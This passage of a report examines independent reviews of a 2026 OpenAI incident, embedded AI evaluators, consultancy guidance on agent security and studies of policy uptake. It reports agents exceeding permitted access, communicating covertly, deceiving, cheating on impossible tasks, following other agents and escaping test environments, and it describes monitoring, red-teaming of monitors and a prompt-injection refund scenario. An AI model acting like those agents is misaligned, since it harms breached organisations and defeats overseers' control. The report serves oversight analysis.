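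These findings depend heavily on AI. The three reviewers could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise them. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The reviewers acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. They could not question the model behind the other 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

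OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been communicating without permission since May, before the review period began, and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, after it ended. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the reviewers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. They also could not ask how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

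OpenAI's technical report covers some of these subjects. An internal team had seen agents communicating in this way in late May. On 27 June, staff on call traced suspicious activity to a test of the same kind and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's programs for monitoring models' reasoning were not running on the tests. The company thinks its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. So the most useful evidence about what OpenAI needed to change comes from OpenAI, and METR and Redwood did not check it.

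### What OpenAI changed

CrowdStrike had a broader brief than METR and Redwood. OpenAI engaged it and other advisers partly to help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. But OpenAI does not say which of its measures came from these advisers, so outsiders cannot compare the advice with what OpenAI did.

The table lists OpenAI's main steps alongside the METR and Redwood review. Most of the steps dated 26 August come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied the technical report.

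| OpenAI's step | Announced | Relation to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Lock away the model most involved in the attack | July | Preceded it |
| Pause some training of models meant for release | 18 August | Came after the first drafts, but no known link |
| Isolate tests better and restrict their internet access | 26 August | Cannot be attributed |
| Monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests | 26 August | Cannot be attributed |
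| After the most severe alerts, pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | 26 August | Cannot be attributed |
| Train models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | 26 August | Fits the findings, but OpenAI studied the same behaviour itself |
| Let a METR and a Redwood employee test its monitoring | Results published 22 October | Followed it |
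| Sign agreements with four outside assessors | 16 November | Followed public pledges and a White House accord |

The reviewers are more likely to have influenced the new training than any of the other August measures. They reported that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and took directions from other agents, and OpenAI now trains its models not to do either. OpenAI says the review informed its own analysis, but its staff had the same records and more time, so they could have reached these conclusions without the reviewers.

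By November OpenAI was also preparing safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It said the work of its four outside assessors complemented them. METR and Redwood had made no recommendations, so neither the safety cases nor the August security measures can be traced to one from them.

The 30-minute rule is more precise than most of the advice governments receive. It specifies which staff must act, what they must do and how long they have, and an outsider with access to the alerts could check whether they did it. Checking whether the monitoring catches the right behaviour is harder. According to METR, the METR and Redwood employees spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. This gave OpenAI specific faults to fix, which the August review had not been asked to provide.

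Before then, on 20 September, an agent in a training run had got past one of the limits on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It had at least begun to implement the tighter restrictions it announced in August, but they were not yet working as intended. The new pause came a month after the review and was a response to this and other incidents.

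### Independence and access

Some readers thought OpenAI had too much control over the review. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, one reader complained that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could delete passages, stop providing free computing, or refuse access after the next incident. This reader wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and said the law should force companies to accept one after sufficiently serious incidents if they would not do so voluntarily. Others gave OpenAI some credit for inviting the reviewers back and thought their report was much better than the company's account alone.

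METR had anticipated the objection in a footnote, writing that its work depends on good relationships with companies and it did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It admitted that these concerns had affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. But it stood by its substantive claims, and it praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request.

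The admission is frank, but the reply covers only what the reviewers wrote. Readers cannot tell what the reviewers left out or softened to preserve the relationship. Refusing a fee does not solve this problem, because METR still needs the company's invitation. However, the reviewers did publish the limits of their evidence in detail, including the weaknesses of OpenAI's own model as an analyst.

Reviewers also need employees to speak freely. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors.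 Even if OpenAI is right about the reasons, the dispute may make employees more careful about what they tell reviewers.

### When the tester makes the mistake

An independent tester can still be careless. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights, ran misconfigured tests in which models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites Anthropic's account that Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off.

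A wrong setting can explain how a model reached the internet, but not everything it did next. The model might have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise, which would call mainly for better tests. It might also have known the company was real and continued anyway, in which case the model would need changes as well. By early October, METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents.

Cyber tests are unusually risky to outsource because testers often switch off the safeguards that stop a model from attacking. A developer that hands such a test to another firm relies on that firm to keep the model contained. The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test environment, so keeping tests in-house doesn't guarantee containment either. In both cases, someone who isn't running the test should check that the environment is sealed before the test starts. Even a firm that advises others on security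 can fail to seal a test environment, so its reputation is a poor substitute for this check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. These "embedded evaluators" could watch a model during training and follow up problems that a test just before release would miss.

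On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their companies' safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC noted that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, what they could see, and who they would report to. A company could therefore meet the pledge with anything from a resident team of evaluators to a short visit by outside ones.

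Anthropic moved first, and by October had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of outside assessor. Assessors in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only assessor in the top tier. In October and November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and one on automated research.

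OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training.

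The table compares METR's August review with two of the later arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Records and staff that OpenAI provided, often on request | Close to that of employees | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
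| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the reviewers can say about it | Whether anything important is missing | What kind of material is missing, and whether they think the removal was justified | How it affects their conclusions |

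Both newer agreements give the reviewers more protection than METR had in August. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's choice of organisations but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise, because they gave access to selected material rather than the access an employee has. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. He feared the company was retreating to the weaker of its two commitments, but hoped the pilot would lead to the stronger one.

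By December, embedded evaluation was under way at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to a first phase. Apollo was still putting its team together when it announced the work, so four months would take it well into 2027. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators station inside the largest banks. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank inspectors have legal authority and a bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes what they find.

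Better access will not overcome the limits of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings in which researchers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to groups of agents adds many more sources of variation. One of the better arguments for embedding evaluators in a company is that they can watch how it uses its models every day, so they should depend less on artificial tests.

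Evaluators also need funding. METR uses its own funds, but by November it was working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other nonprofits have comparable experience. Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy with far more staff, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard, and it could lose much more than its evaluation fee if Anthropic disliked its findings.

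## Management consultancies' advice to companies that use AI agents

Several large consultancies advise companies on using AI, including Accenture, which is also Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Far more companies use AI than develop it. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system usually has no model weights to protect and can't change how the developer trained the model, but it can decide what the system may access and do. McKinsey and Deloitte have published guides to making that decision safely, and both sell help with it.

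### What companies let agents do

An AI agent is a model that can use other software to carry out a task in several steps, without a person approving each one. For example, an agent that handles a shop's refunds reads a customer's email, looks up the order, decides whether the complaint is valid and sends the money. It needs access to the shop's email, customer records and payment system. On a McKinsey podcast, Rich Isenberg, a partner at the firm, called such agency "a transfer of decision rights" and said leaders now have to ask who is accountable when the system acts.

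The refund agent may have too much access, because giving it the whole customer database is quicker than working out which records it needs. It may send a customer's bank details to another company's fraud-checking agent, and nobody will notice if the exchange isn't logged. A fraudster could also send an email with a hidden instruction to approve every refund to a certain account. The agent might obey, because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the customer's email as text and can't reliably tell which to follow. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection.

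If money goes missing, the refunds team, the IT department, the agent's supplier and the model's developer can each claim that someone else should have prevented it. This problem is growing as companies depend on more suppliers. In a Deloitte survey of 662 senior technology leaders in the winter of 2025–26, 63% said their reliance on vendors had increased over the past year.

### The McKinsey and Deloitte guides

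McKinsey's risk practice produced *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* (Klein, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), a "playbook" for technology leaders. A conference organiser republished it in November 2025 ahead of an event at which McKinsey was "Knowledge Partner". Deloitte's guide, which dates from late August 2026 or later, covers how the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of a company's cyber defences, should share responsibility for AI with other executives.

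| | McKinsey | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Errors that spread between agents, false claims of authority, forged identities, unlogged leaks, bad data | Unclear accountability, dependence on vendors, prompt injection, compromised models, unauthorised actions |
| Stage of adoption | Separate questions for before a company uses agents, before it launches a particular use, and during deployment | No stages, but four "moves" for companies that already use AI |
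| Controls | Limits on access, secure messages between agents, logs of actions and reasoning, ways to isolate or shut down an agent | Limits on access, monitoring for odd behaviour, human approval for chosen actions, practice scenarios |
| Owners | Technology, risk and security chiefs, plus an owner for each use | A business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use |
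| Next steps | Find out how the company already uses agents and start building safeguards | Decide who can approve, restrict or pause each use, and test the arrangements |

The guides are good evidence of what the firms recommend in public, but they do not show whether the advice works, because neither firm reports results from companies that followed it.

McKinsey illustrates each of its five risks with a short scenario. In one, an agent that prepares credit data mistakes short-term debt for income, and other agents use the figure to approve a bad loan. In another, an agent mislabels clinical trial results and the error reaches a report for regulators. McKinsey lists these as different risks, although both involve a mistake that passes from one agent to the next without any attacker. The scenarios have no names or dates, unlike the documented cases behind most of RAND's routes. Prompt injection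 is not one of the five risks, though McKinsey recommends filters against manipulative prompts.

Deloitte is more precise about ownership and measurement. It suggests tracking the percentage of agents that have an owner, the percentage with access only to what they need, and the time it takes to revoke an agent's access. But it doesn't set targets, and a company where 95% of agents have an owner could still be at risk if the other 5% can make payments. Deloitte recommends one accountable owner for each use as well as the three in the table. It seems to mean the business owner, but a company could easily appoint all three without settling who is accountable.

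### Completing one recommendation

McKinsey recommends that companies authenticate and log messages between agents and limit what each agent may request. In its hypothetical example, a compromised scheduling agent in a healthcare system asks another agent for patient records, falsely claiming that the request comes from a doctor, and the second agent provides them. The table traces this recommendation through the steps described in the first section.

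| Step | What McKinsey provides |
|---|---|
| Asset | Patient records |
| Attacker | Someone who controls the scheduling agent, with no account of who or how |
| Route | The scheduling agent claims a doctor's authority |
| Likelihood and harm | No likelihood; the harm is a leak of health data |
| Control | Authenticated, logged and limited messages between agents |
| Responsible actor | Technology leaders in general, and whoever owns the use |
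| Means | The company's own rules on access and approval |
| Deadline | None, though McKinsey wants executives to start discussions "promptly" |
| Test of completion | None for this control |

In an invented example, a hospital could fill the gaps by giving its head of clinical systems 60 days to make the records system refuse any request without a doctor's own login, and the authority to switch off the scheduling agent if the work is late. An outside tester would then take over a copy of the agent and try to obtain the records of 100 dummy patients. The hospital would pass if the tester obtained none and staff revoked the agent's access within ten minutes.

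Ordinary software should check logins. If the records agent judged each request itself, a trick that fooled it 3% of the time would still fail on every attempt in about one of every 20 tests of 100 attempts each (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The hospital would then pass the test, but a real attacker could try the trick thousands of times.

### Business value and national security

McKinsey begins with an estimate that AI agents could help create $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in value a year, and presents security as a condition of earning it. It calls the agentic workforce "inevitable", so it mostly asks how to use agents safely and seldom asks which tasks a company should keep away from them. Gladstone, whose client was a government department, could recommend outlawing the largest training runs. A consultancy has less reason to tell clients to wait, especially if it also helps them install AI. According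 to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expects 40% of its 2026 revenue to come from AI-related work.

Treating security as a business matter also affects how much risk seems acceptable. The CISO of a healthcare company told Deloitte that trying to prevent every compromise would make it very hard to get business done, so the aim should be to detect and contain attacks quickly. This makes sense for a server that the company can restore from a backup, but less sense for model weights, because a theft cannot be undone and could harm people outside the company.

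Patient records are like model weights in that stolen copies can't be retrieved, even if the hospital shuts down the agent. McKinsey considers the people such a theft would harm, but mainly as customers who might stop trusting the company or whom the law protects.

### The ministers' letter

British companies can also get free advice from the government. On 15 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the science secretary and the security minister published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The AI Security Institute had estimated that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The ministers treated each company's defences as part of the country's, because criminals look for the weakest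 target.

They asked companies to take three steps:

- Boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk should do so at their next meeting and then regularly. Companies should also rehearse their response to a serious attack.
- Companies should obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protection. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware and software updates.
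- They should follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and join Early Warning, its free service that alerts organisations to possible attacks.

This advice is easier to check than either consultancy's guide. Minutes show whether a board discussed the subject, and a company either has the certificate or doesn't. The advice also probably costs less to follow. Kendall and Jarvis called certification "neither expensive nor difficult" for most businesses, though they gave no price, and small organisations that obtain it can get free cyber insurance. To follow McKinsey's guide, a company has to list all its agents, record their prompts and intermediate reasoning, and find people who can test AI systems. Neither consultancy estimates the cost of following its guide.

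The ministers, however, wanted companies to defend themselves against attackers who use AI, and offered no advice on controlling a company's own agents. A shop with a Cyber Essentials certificate could still have a refund agent that follows instructions in a fraudster's email. But careful rules for agents won't help much if the shop never updates its software.

The government followed up on the letter. By May, the science and technology department, DSIT (2026), was inviting companies to take a Cyber Resilience Pledge and publicising £90 million of new funding for cyber resilience. Black, writing for the communications regulator Ofcom, referred operators of essential services to the ministers' letter and told them to follow the NCSC's advice. Ofcom also promised to contact these operators about their progress, so they have more reason to act than most of the letter's readers.

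### What companies report doing

Official figures on companies' AI security are recent but predate the letter. Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025 for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which DSIT and the Home Office paid for. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, only 24% said they had security practices to manage the risks of AI, which is about 7% of all businesses. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

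The survey question covered AI in general, so a "practice" could be anything from strict limits on an agent to a rule about what staff may type into a chatbot. The survey also can't show whether the practices work.

Consultancies' surveys are harder to interpret. Deloitte reports that only 21% of organisations have mature governance of AI agents, and SecurityBrief New Zealand adds that 23% of companies in the Deloitte survey already used agents. The 21% is not directly comparable with the official 24%, because Deloitte measured the maturity of governance, while the official survey counted any security practice at all, mostly in much smaller businesses. Deloitte also decides what counts as mature and sells services to improve governance, so it benefits commercially from a low figure, though this doesn't make the figure wrong.

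McKinsey claims that 80% of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from AI agents, such as improper exposure of data. That is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's later figure for how many companies use agents, unless the 80% covers only organisations that had already tried them. McKinsey's text doesn't include the sample size or the question asked.

When the official survey also asked businesses where they get advice on cyber security, 27% mentioned outside security or IT consultants and providers without prompting, and only 1% named the NCSC. Many of these advisers are probably local IT firms, since most British businesses are small. When Ipsos read out a list of government schemes and guidance, 58% of businesses recognised at least one. Of these, 38% said they had changed something as a result, while 46% had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier. One in ten had responded by outsourcing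 their cyber security or hiring an outside provider, so free government advice also creates work for these providers.

Only 5% of businesses held the Cyber Essentials certificate, although 24% reported controls in all five areas it covers. Among large businesses, the share with the certificate rose from 21% to 35% in a year. Some businesses told Ipsos that their clients or insurers wanted it, and a large manufacturer said its machines relied on software too old to comply. The rise among large businesses began before the ministers wrote to companies, so a further rise in the next survey would not by itself show that the letter had worked.

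### Deloitte's refund

Consultancies give most of their advice to clients in confidence, so outsiders can't compare the advice with what the client did, or find out whether the client's agents became safer. Mistakes can also stay hidden. The best-documented recent failure came to light because the client was a government department that published the report.

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. A Department of Finance document shows that the job included checking the system's code against legislation and policy. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

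Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that Deloitte's report credited a colleague with a nonexistent book on a subject outside her field. He told Associated Press (2025) that he found up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. He considered the quotation more serious because Deloitte was in effect auditing whether the department complied with the law.

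Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect. In a revised version that appeared in October, it disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system, in writing the report. Deloitte wrote there that the changes did not affect the "findings, and recommendations" (Fortune, 2025), and the department also told the press that the substance was intact. But the department had warned Deloitte in a letter that the errors risked undermining the report's substance and credibility (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025).

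The department's private warning was more accurate. Readers can't use a false reference to check a recommendation, though the recommendation may still be right. The department corrected the report again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported. Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens thought it should have repaid everything. When Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors, Deloitte said only that it had resolved the matter with the client. A week later its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department in a letter, taking responsibility for the firm's failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). A survey that asks companies whether they have such processes would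 have missed this failure to follow them. In November Fortune reported a similar case, in which a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada appeared to contain research fabricated by AI.

### The flaw in McKinsey's AI system

McKinsey's consultants use an internal AI system called Lilli to search the firm's research and answer questions. An AI agent built by CodeWall, a security startup, broke into Lilli on 28 February 2026, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. CodeWall claimed that it could read tens of millions of chat messages and change the instructions that govern Lilli's answers. An attacker who changed those instructions could have influenced the advice of any consultant who relied on the system.

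McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* treats the flaw as confirmed but the extent of the exposure as CodeWall's allegation. CodeWall benefits from a dramatic account because it sells security testing, while McKinsey needs to keep its clients' confidence. McKinsey's statement did not name the forensics firm or include its evidence.

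A security director quoted by The Stack described the weakness as a set of classic software failures that happened to reach an AI system. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey tests its systems rigorously, but that its own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. The flaw doesn't discredit McKinsey's guide, which tells companies to control access to their AI systems. But a client who wants to know whether its own agents are secure should hire someone to attack them, as RAND recommended for developers, rather than rely on a completed checklist.

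Like McKinsey, Bain and BCG had security flaws in their systems. In April CodeWall said it had viewed nearly 10,000 AI conversations on a Bain platform that helps assess companies for investors, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*. Rankiteo reported that Bain disputed CodeWall's account of the scope and said that it had fixed the flaw quickly and that the platform was separate from its main client systems. BCG said the flaw CodeWall found there affected only an isolated store of anonymised, public data.

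## What studies measure about the uptake of policy advice

Some mayors, cities and federal agencies have given researchers more access than the consultancies' clients have, which has allowed researchers to measure what happens after advice arrives. In the best studies, researchers randomly chose which officials received advice and compared them with officials who did not, which was not possible in any of the AI security cases. Most of the studies concern cheap measures such as letters to taxpayers, so some results apply to AI security better than others.

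### An email to every state legislator

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested how to interest American state legislators in AI policy. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed webinar invitations to more than 7,300 legislative offices, randomly varying the message. Some offices received a story, others received neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about the mistaken arrest of a man named Robert Williams because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

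Compared with the control message, messages with facts raised engagement by 28% and messages with stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. Advisers on AI security often choose a frame to suit their audience, but in this experiment legislators of both parties engaged about as much with messages about ethics as with messages about economic competition. The emails did not mention extinction or stolen model weights, so messages about those risks might have drawn more or less engagement.

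A click falls short of even citation, the lowest grade of uptake, and far short of legislation. The increases are also relative, so if 5 offices in 100 would have responded anyway, a 34% increase brings the number to fewer than 7.

The experiment took place a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many legislators knew little about AI. Those in states that had not yet legislated on AI were the most likely to respond, so an introductory email would probably attract less interest now. Party may also matter more now. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a later survey of 129 state legislators to examine whether AI policy is becoming less bipartisan.

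### What Brazilian mayors did with research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors. These mayors have considerable power over local policy, so a researcher who persuades one can see whether policy changes.

In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would achieve in their own municipality. They could then buy the results of a real study with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and they valued large studies more than small ones. Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter did not change theirs.

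The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a convention in 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session about trials showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. In the control group, 32% did, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

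Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so being invited had a much smaller effect than attending, about 3.8 percentage points (0.379 × 10). The organisers therefore had to invite about 26 mayors for each additional municipality that sent letters, which is still a good result for a short talk and a printed summary.

Something other than the evidence may have persuaded the mayors. The session could simply have reminded them that collecting taxes was important, although they did not become more likely to adopt financial incentives for paying, another common tax policy. Hjort and colleagues also concede that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

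This result should apply best to cheap measures that one person can order. A developer's chief executive who had never thought about how many accounts can read the model weights might well reduce the number after a 45-minute briefing. The result is much weaker evidence that advice would lead to the adoption of SL5, RAND's highest security level, which would cost billions and need help from several agencies. The mayors also heard about a measure that researchers had tested repeatedly in randomised trials, and advisers on AI security can't offer that kind of evidence.

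### Why cities drop improvements that work

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) found that 30 American cities abandoned most of the improvements they had tested. It followed up 73 randomised trials that the cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on small changes that influence people's behaviour. One trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version.

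The conditions for uptake were unusually good. City staff helped design the new messages and dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. Afterwards, the advisers sent a short report and presented the results to the city's leaders. Even so, cities later used a tested message in only 27% of cases.

The table gives the counts from a policy brief of the same title by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), along with the average predictions of 118 researchers and practitioners. The first three rows divide the 73 trials by result, and the last two divide them by whether the city already sent that kind of message.

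| Trials | Adopted | Rate | Experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, or a negative one | 4 of 16 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% | 23% |
| Positive effect, statistically significant | 10 of 33 | 30% | 47% |
| New message created for the trial | 6 of 52 | 12% | 30% |
| Change to a message the city already sent | 14 of 21 | 67% | 41% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a message that had failed in its trial as one that had clearly worked. Adoption rose from 17% among the trials with the smallest effects to 38% among those with the largest, but this could be chance. With only 73 trials, the study could have missed a moderate influence of evidence on adoption.

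Whether the city already sent the message mattered much more. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a budget for it, so it only has to change the words. If the city created the letter for a trial, someone has to decide to send it again, and usually no one did. DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia. They found the same gap between existing and new messages for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and when comparing departments of the same city, so neither printing costs nor differences between well-run and badly run cities can explain it. They did not randomly assign which messages were new, so a hidden difference between the two groups may account for some of the gap.

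The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages. Having decision-makers make it a priority was among the top answers, while stronger evidence and simple reminders came last.

Of these findings, the effect of existing routines seems most likely to apply to AI security. The SL5 Task Force's overlay on an existing catalogue of controls and the AI clause in Britain's cyber bill both take advantage of it. But an existing procedure can also change who has to follow the advice, as in Britain.

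*Think tanks and impact* (2025), published by On Think Tanks, retells a story from Damien King, who runs the Caribbean Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Jamaica. A minister enthusiastically endorsed one of the institute's reports, then implemented none of its recommendations over the next seven years. King concluded that advisers should study how civil servants work, because they stay when ministers leave and often decide whether a policy goes ahead. Brazil's state-funded Institute for Applied Economic Research has gone further and seconds a quarter of its staff to ministries. King's story is one adviser's account of one minister, but it is a reason not to count endorsements as influence.

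### Advisers that keep count

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracks whether its recommendations are implemented. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, by the end of September 2025 agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations it made in 2020. GAO counts only full implementation. Its staff must verify an agency's claims, for example by obtaining documents, and a senior executive reviews each recommendation they mark as implemented.

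GAO used to give agencies four years to implement its recommendations. By that measure, the implementation rate was 75% to 77% from 2020 to 2023, then fell to 70% in 2024. In 2025 GAO extended the window to five years, explaining that problems had become more complex and agencies needed more time, and the rate returned to 77%. GAO's past data suggested that the extra year would add about four percentage points, so more than half of the apparent recovery probably came from the longer window.

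Any measure with a fixed time window misses recommendations that are implemented after the window closes. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Education Department set minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers. The department did so in October 2024, more than four years after GAO had counted the recommendation as not implemented in its measure.

The 77% figure is a much better measure of uptake than a client's opinion. GAO also surveys congressional staff, and 98% of those who replied thought its work arrived on time, but only about 2% replied. The 77% figure still shows only that agencies acted, and some might have acted anyway. When GAO claims a financial or other benefit, its staff must document that its work caused the change. These claims go through several internal reviews, but GAO is still judging its own influence.

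A think tank is unlikely to match GAO's rate. In 2025, GAO spent 96% of its review resources on work that Congress had requested or required, so its recommendations usually reach agencies with Congress behind them. GAO also has more than 3,500 staff, and it checks on old recommendations at least once a year and publishes their status. In 2025 it sent letters to the heads of 31 departments and agencies about the most important recommendations they had not finished implementing. It also tries to make only recommendations that are specific, feasible and addressed to someone with the authority to act. This is good practice, but it also raises the rate by excluding advice like Gladstone's proposals for a new regulator and a cap on training.

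Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to recommend a national cyber strategy. Unlike GAO, the commission had four members of Congress among its commissioners, and they could introduce the draft legislation it published. A successor project tallies progress each year, using intermediate grades such as "nearing implementation" as well as full implementation. Having legislators as members makes adoption more likely, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the commission caused it, since a senator who served on the commission might have introduced the same bill anyway.

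The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also had a mandate from Congress. In a letter introducing its *Final Report*, the commission's executive director, Yll Bajraktari, wrote that federal departments had lent it civilian and military staff and that members of Congress had worked closely with it. The letter is good evidence that the commission had access to people who could use its advice, but it can't show what they did with the advice, because Bajraktari wrote it as the commission finished its work. GAO has permanent staff to track what happens to its recommendations, while a temporary commission needs somebody else to do this after it closes.

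Outside advisers on AI security could copy some of these methods, such as drafting legal text and publishing a yearly list of which recommendations an institution has carried out, with the evidence. Having a mandate may matter more, but they can't give themselves one.

### What a citation can show

For advisers who don't follow up their recommendations, citations are often the only record of uptake. Kim and colleagues found that government bodies preferred to cite think tanks, but only when the cited documents drew on scientific papers. Among the roughly 81,000 cited documents they examined, those that drew on no scientific papers usually came from another government body. This suggests that officials use think tanks partly to find and interpret research. However, the test for drawing on science is generous, since one reference to a scientific paper is enough.

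Citations also depend on politics. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. A high citation count may therefore mean that an adviser is popular with people who already agree with it. Kim and colleagues found that documents citing scientific papers circulated more widely across the political divide. This is only an association, and the topics on which both sides cite science may be less divisive, so the finding doesn't show that citing more research would help advisers on AI security reach both sides.

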